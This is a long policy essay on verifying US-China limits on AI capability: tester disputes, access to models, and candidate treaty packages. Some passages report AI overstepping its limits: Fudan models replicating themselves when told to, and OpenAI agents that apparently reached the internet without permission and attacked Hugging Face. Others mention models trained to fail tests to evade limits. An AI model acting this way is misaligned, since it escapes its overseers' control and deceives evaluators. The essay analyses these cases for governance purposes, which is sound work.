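DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models only two months old. Testing skill explbains little of the disagreement with CAISI, which could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek had reported results on other tests, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results and included questions that weren't public. The choice of tests alone moved the model's apparent position by six months. Under a treaty, that choice could determine who was restricted. A limit of 90 percent on the mathematics test would cover both models in the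 table, while one of 60 percent on PortBench would cover only the American model.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, led to a similar disagreement. Z.ai placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, but it did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no hacking scores. A treaty that relied on self-testing would need to make such scores compulsory.

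In both cases the developer claimed more than the foreign tester found. A company selling a model wants it to look strong, and an American agency has some reason to show that Chinese products are behind. Under an agreement that limited capability, Z.ai would want a low score and CAISI would want to find a high one, so their behavior in 2026 is a poor guide to how they would behave then.

CAISI would also have trouble persuading Beijing that it was neutral. When NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who described a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* repeated the word "adversary". When CAISI later evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, it also scored how often the model agreed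 with "CCP talking points". That score may be useful to an American buyer, but it doesn't belong in a test of whether a model can hack.

Reactions to the tests have been skeptical. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and notes that the gap widens in CAISI's chart but stays about the same on an independent index. In September, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carried a Chinese translation of an American think tank's report, which called for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The Chinese editors warned readers that the report did not represent objective fact, and described its talk of security threats as lobbying for measures to hold China back. The 72-hour deadline would also leave little time for elicitation.

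The two countries' media measure the AI gap between the US and China in different units. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a performance difference of about 3 percent, the smallest on record. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind, and Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports estimates of up to nine months. These figures can all be right, because three points may separate models released many months apart on a test that every good model nearly completes.

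*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, compares open-weight models, which can be downloaded, with the best closed models, but only on hacking. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

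AISI says its set-up probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it did not tune the settings for each one. When it raised the limit on the short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, each open model still matched the same closed model as before. The comparison between models was therefore more robust than any single score. That comparison is useful for estimating how far behind China is, but less useful for a treaty, whose parties would need to know whether a particular model had exceeded a particular threshold.

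### Fudan's self-replicating models

None of these evaluations compares American testers with Chinese ones. The closest comparison is an older dispute in which the Chinese testers reported more capability.

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems could copy themselves. They gave each model a harness and told it to replicate itself on the same machine. A trial succeeded if the model left a separate, working copy running. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in nine of ten trials, and Llama-3.1-70B, from the American company Meta, succeeded in five.

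This was surprising because OpenAI and Google had recently rated much stronger models, o1 and Gemini 1.0, at the lowest risk level for self-replication. The Fudan team soon found, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including one whose model was small enough to run on a personal computer.

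One possible explanation is that Fudan's testers were better at elicitation. They say they mostly followed the American companies' approach but improved the harness, which prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and write out what it still lacked before acting. Another is that they set an easier task. The model's weights and code were already in a folder it could open, so it didn't have to extract them from a company's guarded servers, which would be a large part of the problem for o1. But Pan and colleagues argue that their task was more demanding, because the copy had to work as well as the original and could then copy itself. OpenAI and Google had tested separate skills related to replication instead of the whole process.

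Neither side could settle the matter by repeating the other's test. Fudan couldn't download o1 or Gemini, and a copy that still depended on OpenAI's servers would not have been separate anyway. The Fudan team, which released its own harness, also complained that the American companies had published too little about theirs for anyone to reproduce their results.

Later research has not resolved the dispute. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Two of the studies, Fudan's and a Western one, dealt with autonomous replication, and their findings conflicted. The reviewers rated the evidence "speculative". This rating reflects the quality of the studies and does not imply that the danger is small. Newer models may well do better.

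If a treaty had prohibited "models capable of self-replication", Beijing could have cited Fudan's result against Meta's model, and Washington could have cited the American companies' tests in reply. Beijing might have hesitated because Alibaba's model did better at the same task. The case shows that treaty drafters shouldn't assume American testers are more skilled. It doesn't prove that Chinese testers are, because the difference in results may come entirely from the task.

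### Access is a separate problem

Fudan's testers could examine Meta's model because Meta had released the weights, but they could not do the same with OpenAI's. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models for download, while the strongest American models are closed, so American testers have an advantage unrelated to their skill.

| What the tester can do | With a downloadable Chinese model | With a closed American model |
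|---|---|---|
| Test without the developer seeing the questions | Yes | No |
| Remove refusals by further training | Yes | No |
| Repeat the test on the same model a year later | Yes | Only if the developer still offers it |
| Avoid the developer's filters | Yes | Only if the developer turns them off |

CAISI used only part of its advantage. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers but didn't remove the model's refusals, which it notes others could do. It tested the American models in versions with their outer safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't get. A Chinese tester with an ordinary account would meet those safeguards and might record a refusal where CAISI recorded a successful attack.

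Limited access hampers skilled testers too. AISI and CAISI examined another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, shortly before its developer, Moonshot, was due to release the weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking skill rested on a single set of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. They could still tell that Kimi K3 was well behind the American leaders. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leaders, although it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Judging a model close to an agreed limit would have been much harder.

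In the invented example, suppose B's testers find a third less through a filtered service than they would with full access. A's model then scores 65 instead of 97.5. If B's testers became as skilled as A's but still used the filtered service, the model would score 78. With full access but no extra skill, it would score 97.5. B's testers would need both full access and A's level of skill to raise the score to 117 and put the model over the threshold.

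Negotiators can grant testers access to models but not skill at testing them. Even so, Washington would find it hard to agree to that access. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China claimed that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees described Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. A treaty tester would also send many questions and collect the answers. American companies would want to limit the number of questions, and Chinese testers would object that too few make a bad test.

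A treaty might also lead Chinese developers to stop releasing their models' weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.2's successor in August 2026 for two weeks of safety testing with chosen security partners. Under cross-testing, a Chinese developer would have a strong reason to withhold its weights, because releasing them would give American testers everything they needed to show that its model exceeded the limit. A demonstrated standard would create the same incentive, because anyone can test a downloadable model and publish a higher score.

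### Do developers know their own models best?

In the invented example, a tester is equally good with every model, but real developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. OpenAI's knowledge of its own settings nearly tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3.

This would make A's testers less effective on B's model. If each country's testers bring out ten percentage points less of a foreign model's ceiling, A's testers get 92 from B's model and B's get 84.5 from A's. Cross-testing then no longer favors A, but only because it misses both breaches. The developer's own staff are best able to find a breach, but they also have the most to lose by finding it.

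Commercial models offer a partial way around this. A company has to give paying customers settings that work, and CAISI followed the developers' recommendations when it tested both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. A treaty could require that testers receive the same settings as customers, so that a company would have to make its own product worse to mislead them. This wouldn't work for a model that the developer never sells, and customers who use a model for office work won't notice if the recommended settings make it worse at hacking.

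### Do methods spread too fast to matter?

Ordinary testing methods spread quickly. CAISI runs its agents with Inspect, testing software from Britain's AISI, and publishes its token budgets. Fudan published its harness. ARC Prize was using OpenAI's memory settings within about two months. If all good methods spread like this, B would not stay far behind for long.

But the methods that spread are the ones somebody wanted to publish. OpenAI explained its settings because they made its model look better. A government agency that found a new way to draw hacking skill out of a model would have good reason to keep it secret, both to use in its own operations and to stop others from using it. Methods would also have to spread quickly relative to how fast models improve. In the example, a country's best models spend six months in the range where only A's testers would flag them. A method that took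 nine months to reach B would arrive after those models had passed through that range, and by then A might have a newer method.

The side that is better at testing probably has a small advantage in standard tests of published models and a larger one in secret work on hacking, which is also where a capability limit would matter most.

### Could the weaker tester still gain?

A biased rule can be better than no rule, depending on what each state gains from restraining the other and loses by being restrained. In the example, suppose A gains 70 from a restriction on B's model and loses 60 from one on its own, while B gains 50 from a restriction on A's model and loses 30 from one on its own.

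| Arrangement | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Joint protocol at B's level, or no agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Self-testing | −60 | 50 |
| Cross-testing | 70 | −30 |
| Pooled methods, before any cost of teaching | 10 | 20 |

Each state would most prefer an arrangement that restricts only the other. Only pooled methods leave both better off than they would be with no agreement.

B might still accept cross-testing if it expected the bias to be temporary. Suppose A's next model, a year later, has a ceiling of 140. B's testers would get 105 from it, and from then on the agreement would restrict both states. B would lose 30 in the first year and gain 20 in each later year, for a net gain of 10 after three years. But B would have to believe that A would stay in the agreement once A was restricted too. The ABM talks give it little reason to believe this, since both countries reversed their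 positions when the lead in the disputed weapon passed from one to the other.

The values in the table also reflect perceived threat, which test scores don't measure. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American policy follows the perceived threat from China more than the benchmarks, which have consistently shown Chinese models behind. If that is right, a fairer test might do little to change how much Washington values restricting China.

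### Remedies for unequal skill

The simplest remedy is for both states to test both models and count the higher result. In the example, that gives 117 for A's model and 103.5 for B's, so the agreement restricts both without A having to train B's testers. But the 117 comes from A's own staff. If they falsely reported 95, the higher result for A's model would be B's 97.5, and the model would escape the restriction. B couldn't do the same, because A's test would still put B's model under the restriction whatever B reported. The rule therefore depends on the honesty of the side that tests better, even though it applies to both states in the same way.

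Counting the higher result also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a compliant model, the chance that at least one of two independent tests will do so is nearly 10 percent. The states could reduce this risk by requiring the tester with the higher score to reproduce it on new tasks in front of the other side, though this might reveal the tester's method.

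Testers from a third country would be useful even if they weren't especially good, because a tester who is equally skilled with both models will never do what cross-testing does and flag only the weaker one. At 80 percent skill, such a tester would get 104 from A's model and 92 from B's. A would complain that B had escaped, but the agreement would at least restrict the more capable model first. This only works if the tester has equal access to both models. If the same tester had B's weights but could reach A's model only through a filtered service, which again lowered the score by a third, A's model would get 69 and rank below B's.

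It is hard to say who the third party would be. AISI has the experience, but it tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept a close American partner as a referee. China isn't in the international network of testing bodies. A country acceptable to both would probably have to build up its testing skill first, with help from the two states it would be judging.

Sharing methods after a delay would ease A's worry about teaching a rival to hack, because A could fix the weaknesses a new method exposed before B learned it. Similarly, AISI describes the lag between closed and downloadable models as time for defenders to prepare. But until A shared the method, the joint test would run at B's level and restrict neither model. A delay makes more sense for techniques specific to attacks than for settings that help a model remember its work. Those settings are useful for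 almost everything and will probably become public anyway, so A loses little by sharing them at once. A could also apply an attack technique inside a sealed test facility and release only the score, if B were willing to accept a result it couldn't check.

The parties could also correct for skill, much as seismologists corrected for the rock under Semipalatinsk. Both teams would test a model with a hidden ability whose true level is known. If A's team recovered 90 percent of it and B's recovered 75, the parties would multiply B's later results by 1.2, raising its score for A's model from 97.5 to 117. The seismic correction depended on geology, but B's testers could inflate this one by deliberately underperforming in the trial. If they recovered only 60 percent, the multiplier would rise to 1.5 and A's model would score 146. A would therefore insist on a maximum correction, and the parties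 would argue over that maximum instead of over skill.

Concessions look more promising because they don't require anyone to measure skill. If A lost 25 by teaching B, pooling methods would leave A 15 worse off overall. B gains 20 from pooling, so it could offer A a concession worth between 15 and 20, and both would benefit. If A lost more than 30 by teaching B, no concession could make the agreement benefit both.

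Each country could give the other's testers something they lack. Washington could offer supervised access to American companies' closed models, and Beijing could require Chinese developers to hold back their weights until a joint test was finished. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 suggests that a Chinese developer can accept a short wait, but the delay was voluntary and Z.ai chose the partners who did the testing.

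## What could Washington and Beijing accept?

Washington and Beijing opened official talks on AI in 2026. By late November they had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of the reported outcomes limits how capable a model may be.

### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

During President Trump's summit in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the two countries would draw up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue a few days later. It gave no details beyond the hope that AI would serve human civilization and the common welfare, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip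 Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

President Xi came to Washington in September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The fact sheet called AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for it. An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, notes that neither government explained what counts as an incident or which agency would use the channel. Under almost any definition, Washington would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face in July. It's less clear that Washington would have had to report the first sign of trouble, in May, when an OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission.

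On November 10 Bessent gave a speech in New York about relations with China. In the prepared text, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the talks have come to discussing a capability limit, but each government could meet the expectation by describing how it runs tests, without testing any particular model or revealing a score.

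Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version but less specific. In 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, if both governments interpret it the same way.

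The presidents plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What Washington wants to protect

American officials want above all to keep their lead. In June, Bessent said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen, he called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

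A common capability line is hard to reconcile with this aim because the leader reaches it first. CAISI estimated in the spring that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind. A ban on anything above a fixed line would therefore stop American developers about eight months before Chinese ones, and the American lead would be gone once Chinese developers reached the line. This is true under any of the three standards. Washington could more easily accept a line that triggered security and reporting duties, because American companies could meet those duties and continue.

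Trump has spoken both for and against regulating AI. Before the September summit he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. These remarks would be consistent if Trump objects to rules written by many governments but not to a bargain with Xi. The remarks were informal, however, and he hasn't proposed any particular regulation.

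The American lead may also explain why the talks began. Lawder reported that in May Bessent said he doubted there would be discussions if China were ahead, and spoke of putting in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values". Its lead gives Washington a reason to write a testing protocol soon, while its bargaining position is strong. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of advanced models. But it also calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and tightening chip export controls, so Beijing has grounds to suspect that a protocol would be another way for Washington to compete with China.

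### What Beijing wants to protect

Xi has asked for human control of AI at both autumn summits. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supports testing AI according to its level of risk, but also insists on respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. Beijing could therefore endorse tests in principle and still refuse to admit American testers.

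Some Chinese commentators are suspicious of American motives. Asia Times (2026) describes a view in state media that Washington sought the talks because it feared losing the race, and would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. By contrast, an analysis from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

If a test showed that a Chinese model exceeded the agreed limit, Washington might use the result to justify new export controls. Beijing would probably want both countries to promise not to base trade restrictions on treaty results, but an American government could always say it had acted on other evidence. Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspections, but that offer may be losing value. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese buyers can get under license, yet TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge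 of military AI* reports that they have ordered few while China develops its own.

Beijing also has to consider its developers' open models, which spread abroad because anyone can download them. A ban on releasing the weights of models that exceed the standard would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, while a ban on using such models internally would do more harm to the Americans. Negotiators could agree on a standard and still disagree on what should happen when a model exceeds it.

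Chinese researchers have already defined their own capability thresholds. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning, in areas that include hacking, biological weapons and self-replication. An accompanying report on tests of recent models found that none crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line.

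The American company OpenAI reasoned similarly when it said that it couldn't rule out its highest level of hacking ability, before it decided that Astra had reached that level. Experts in both countries treat a model's failure on a test as incomplete evidence that it lacks a capability, which is the premise of an elicitable standard. However, the Shanghai framework is voluntary, and its assessments depend on the deployment environment and the source of the threat as well as the model's capability, so the same model could be acceptable in one setting and not in another.

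### The three standards from each capital

Each standard suits the two governments differently because of the kinds of models their companies make.

| Standard | Attraction for Washington | Risk for Washington | Attraction for Beijing | Risk for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Can test open Chinese models without permission | American companies publish evidence against their own models | No foreign inspectors | Americans can keep testing its open models until one crosses the line |
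| Elicitable | Covers skills that Chinese developers haven't tested for | Chinese testers might learn how closed models work | Access to models its testers can't download | The protocol may reflect American methods and priorities |
| Possibility | Covers hidden Chinese capabilities | Its stronger models are the first suspects | Puts most pressure on the leader | Washington could make accusations that Beijing can't disprove |

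A demonstrated standard seems to favor the United States because its developers keep their models closed, but what they publish about those models offsets part of the advantage. Under a treaty, Beijing could have cited OpenAI's own statements about Astra and the Hugging Face attack. Chinese developers publish fewer results about dangerous skills, so Washington would have to get more of its evidence by testing their models itself, which it could no longer do if they stopped releasing weights.

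Beijing stands to gain from an elicitable standard, despite its concern for sovereignty, because reciprocal testing would give Chinese testers a kind of access to closed American models that they can't buy. Because of that access, Washington would probably accept the standard only if the tests revealed very little beyond a score.

### Exchanging test results

Negotiators could combine the standards with different kinds of checking. In the most modest package, each government would require its developers to test declared models and would send the results to the other. This would go a step beyond the exchange of practices that Bessent described. Washington would give up little, since American companies already publish long reports on their leading models. Beijing would give up somewhat more, since at least one Chinese developer, Z.ai, has released a leading model without hacking scores.

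The exchange would be a confidence-building measure rather than a limit. The results would show each government what the other was testing for, and if one country's reports never mentioned biological weapons, its rival could ask why. But neither could detect a weak test or a false score, and neither would have to report on models it hadn't declared.

### Running a shared protocol at home

The governments could instead agree on a harness, a token budget and scoring rules, and each run the same tests on its own models. No foreign tester would enter either country's laboratories. The scores would also be comparable, which would prevent many honest disagreements like those among the American, British and Singaporean testers in 2024.

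Washington and Beijing could keep the most sensitive tasks out of the shared protocol. For example, they could exchange a practice set of ordinary hacking puzzles and describe their secret pathogen tests only in general terms. Before testing anything secret, they could both run the practice set on a downloadable model and explain any difference in their scores.

Agreement on the downloadable model would not prove that either government was honest about its own models. A developer could still train a model to fail tests, or submit a weaker one. Self-testing would also disadvantage the better testers, as in the invented example of unequal skill.

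### Cross-testing in a trusted facility

Each state could bring its models to a secure facility where the other's testers would run the protocol without taking the weights away. This would catch many of the weak or dishonest tests that self-testing allows, but it would be the hardest package to accept because each government would rely on security that its rival might defeat.

The facility's location is also a problem. A facility in China would need enough advanced chips to run the largest American models, and Washington restricts the sale of those chips. A facility in a third country might conflict with the Commerce Department's new limits on Chinese access to advanced processors in overseas data centers. A facility in the United States would avoid both restrictions, but Beijing would have to bring its unreleased models onto its rival's territory. The governments could build two facilities,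 each holding the host's models, but visiting testers would then have to trust the host's chips.

A trial with obsolete models would reveal fewer secrets than one with current models. Each state could submit a closed model that its developers had replaced a year earlier and see whether the other state learned anything it shouldn't have. The trial would test the facility, but not whether either state would submit a current model, which is the hardest decision.

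### A layered rule

A layered rule would use different evidence at different stages:

1. If a developer trains a model with more than an agreed amount of computation, its government declares the model.
2. Testers run the agreed protocol on every declared model. If the score reaches the line, security and reporting duties begin.
3. If anyone demonstrates the capability by another method or in the real world, the duties begin whatever the protocol score was. Both states must first be able to confirm the demonstration.

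A model is over the line if its highest score in either A, the agreed tests, or R(m), the recorded ones, is at least T. The rule therefore combines the elicitable and demonstrated standards. If the protocol excludes fine-tuning, the fictional Heron scores 57 when the agreement is signed, and no duties apply until the independent researcher gets 63 a year later. The stronger protocol gives 66, so the duties begin at once. Heron's unknown best score of 81 has no effect unless someone reaches it.

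Crossing the capability threshold would trigger a government's duties under the agreement, and the government would be in breach only if it didn't carry them out within, say, 30 days. If crossing the threshold were itself a breach, an outsider's discovery could put a government in violation overnight and give it a strong reason to dispute the result.

Some laws already use training computation as a trigger. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law uses 10²⁶. But because training keeps getting more efficient, the parties would have to lower the trigger regularly. They would also have to extend the declaration requirement to small models distilled from declared ones.

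The final stage provides some protection when the trigger fails, because it also covers undeclared models. But it works only if somebody sees what the model can do, and a state could still hide a small model in a military laboratory. Concealment would also have to leave a state much worse off than fulfilling the duties would.

| Package | What each state reveals | Easiest way to cheat | Likely objection from Washington | Likely objection from Beijing |
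|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged results | Scores and a summary of methods | Report a weak test | Beijing could report anything | It reveals capabilities that aren't public |
| Shared protocol at home | Comparable scores and practice tasks | Train the model to fail | The protocol may teach elicitation methods | Washington would write most of it |
| Cross-testing | A model's answers, and more if security fails | Submit the wrong model | Chinese testers would come close to American weights | Foreign testers would infringe its sovereignty |
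| Layered rule | Large training runs, scores and incidents | Stay below the computation trigger | It would bind American developers first | It would restrict open models, which are easy to test |

The exchange of results seems achievable at the Miami meeting, since it would only extend what Bessent has said he expects. A protocol that each country runs at home would need months of technical work but no inspections. The layered rule could begin with home testing, and the governments could add cross-testing if a facility proved secure. But they would first have to agree to limit capability at all, which neither has publicly offered to do.

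### Would it be easier to limit uses?

The Shenzhen understanding limits one use of AI. It would let both countries build a model able to plan a war, as long as a human was involved in starting any major operation. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", and a limit on use can be kept separate from competition because it lets Washington keep its lead and Beijing keep releasing its models.

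Governments generally seem to find uses easier to prohibit than capabilities. A 2026 survey of twenty jurisdictions found 90 prohibitions on uses of AI and 24 on capabilities. But a government can investigate and punish people who break its bans at home, whereas Washington couldn't search a Chinese military headquarters to find out whether an officer had approved an attack.

The limit would also be easy to meet with little human judgment. If a system proposes 200 targets an hour and one officer approves each, the officer has 18 seconds per target and may do little more than agree with the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organization, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would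 monitor it. Neither has defined a "major" action. In September, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

A use limit helps most when a government controls the system and the harm would be visible. A ban on attacking power grids with AI could deter a state that feared retaliation. It would do little against a criminal who had downloaded the same model, and it wouldn't cover an AI system that acted without anyone's instructions, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face.

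Some of the governments' own aims also require judging capability. In May, Bessent wanted to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, which requires someone to determine which models are powerful enough to protect. The governments could avoid calling this a capability limit, but they would still need a test and a threshold.

Scientists from both countries have moved between the two approaches. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent Chinese and Western researchers. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines mostly in terms of capability: no AI system "should be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Read literally, "should be able to" is a possibility standard. The statement also called for developers to show that their systems wouldn't cross the lines.

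Their Shanghai statement of July 2025 called for verifiable red lines for AI behavior that account for both what a system can do and how inclined it is to do it. Inclination matters for accidents, since a capable model that reliably refuses to attack anyone is safer than one that doesn't. An inclination to refuse is less useful against a hostile state, which could train it away. The statements show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on what to fear, but the signatories don't negotiate for their governments.

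The two countries could also combine limits on use with limits on capability. For example, they could ban everyone from using AI to attack power grids, and require extra security only for models that a test showed could carry out such an attack. If the test missed a capable model, the ban would still apply.

### How easy should it be to leave?

A state may accept an imperfect standard if it can leave quickly when the standard fails. The ABM and INF treaties each required six months' notice to withdraw. If the length of the longest hacking task a model can complete kept doubling every 45 days, it would grow about sixteenfold during that notice period. That doubling time is in the middle of the range recently reported for AISI's larger test budget.

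A quick exit can partly make up for slow verification. Suppose a state gains 20 from an agreement if its rival complies, and loses 5 for every month that it remains bound while its rival cheats. If it needs six months to discover the cheating and another six to leave, it loses 60, so it should sign only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 25 percent. If it could leave in one month, it would lose 35 and could accept a chance of up to about 36 percent. Discovering the cheating in one month, but still taking six to leave, would have the same effect.

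Allowing a quick exit also makes each state's promises less valuable to the other. The leading state could stay while the agreement restricted its rival, then leave when its own models reached the line. In the invented example of unequal testers, state B accepted a loss in the first year because the agreement would restrict A later. If A could leave at a month's notice, B would probably refuse to sign.

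The agreement could let a state respond to a suspected breach without withdrawing. If Beijing refused a required test, Washington could suspend tests of an equivalent American model and resume them when Beijing complied. The agreement could also expire after two years unless both governments renewed it. Each renewal would give them a chance to replace an outdated protocol, and either could leave by declining to renew, without accusing the other of a breach.

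An agreement's political form also affects how easily it can be adopted and abandoned. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can usually abandon it as easily. The Shenzhen understanding is weaker still because it has no written text, so either government can reinterpret it without announcing a withdrawal.

Leaving the agreement would not undo everything done under it. Chinese testers who had learned how an American model worked would still know it, and American testers who had taught their best elicitation methods couldn't take them back. Exchanged scores are less sensitive and become outdated within months. A Chinese developer that had withheld a model's weights could publish them the day the agreement ended, and Washington could not recall the copies.
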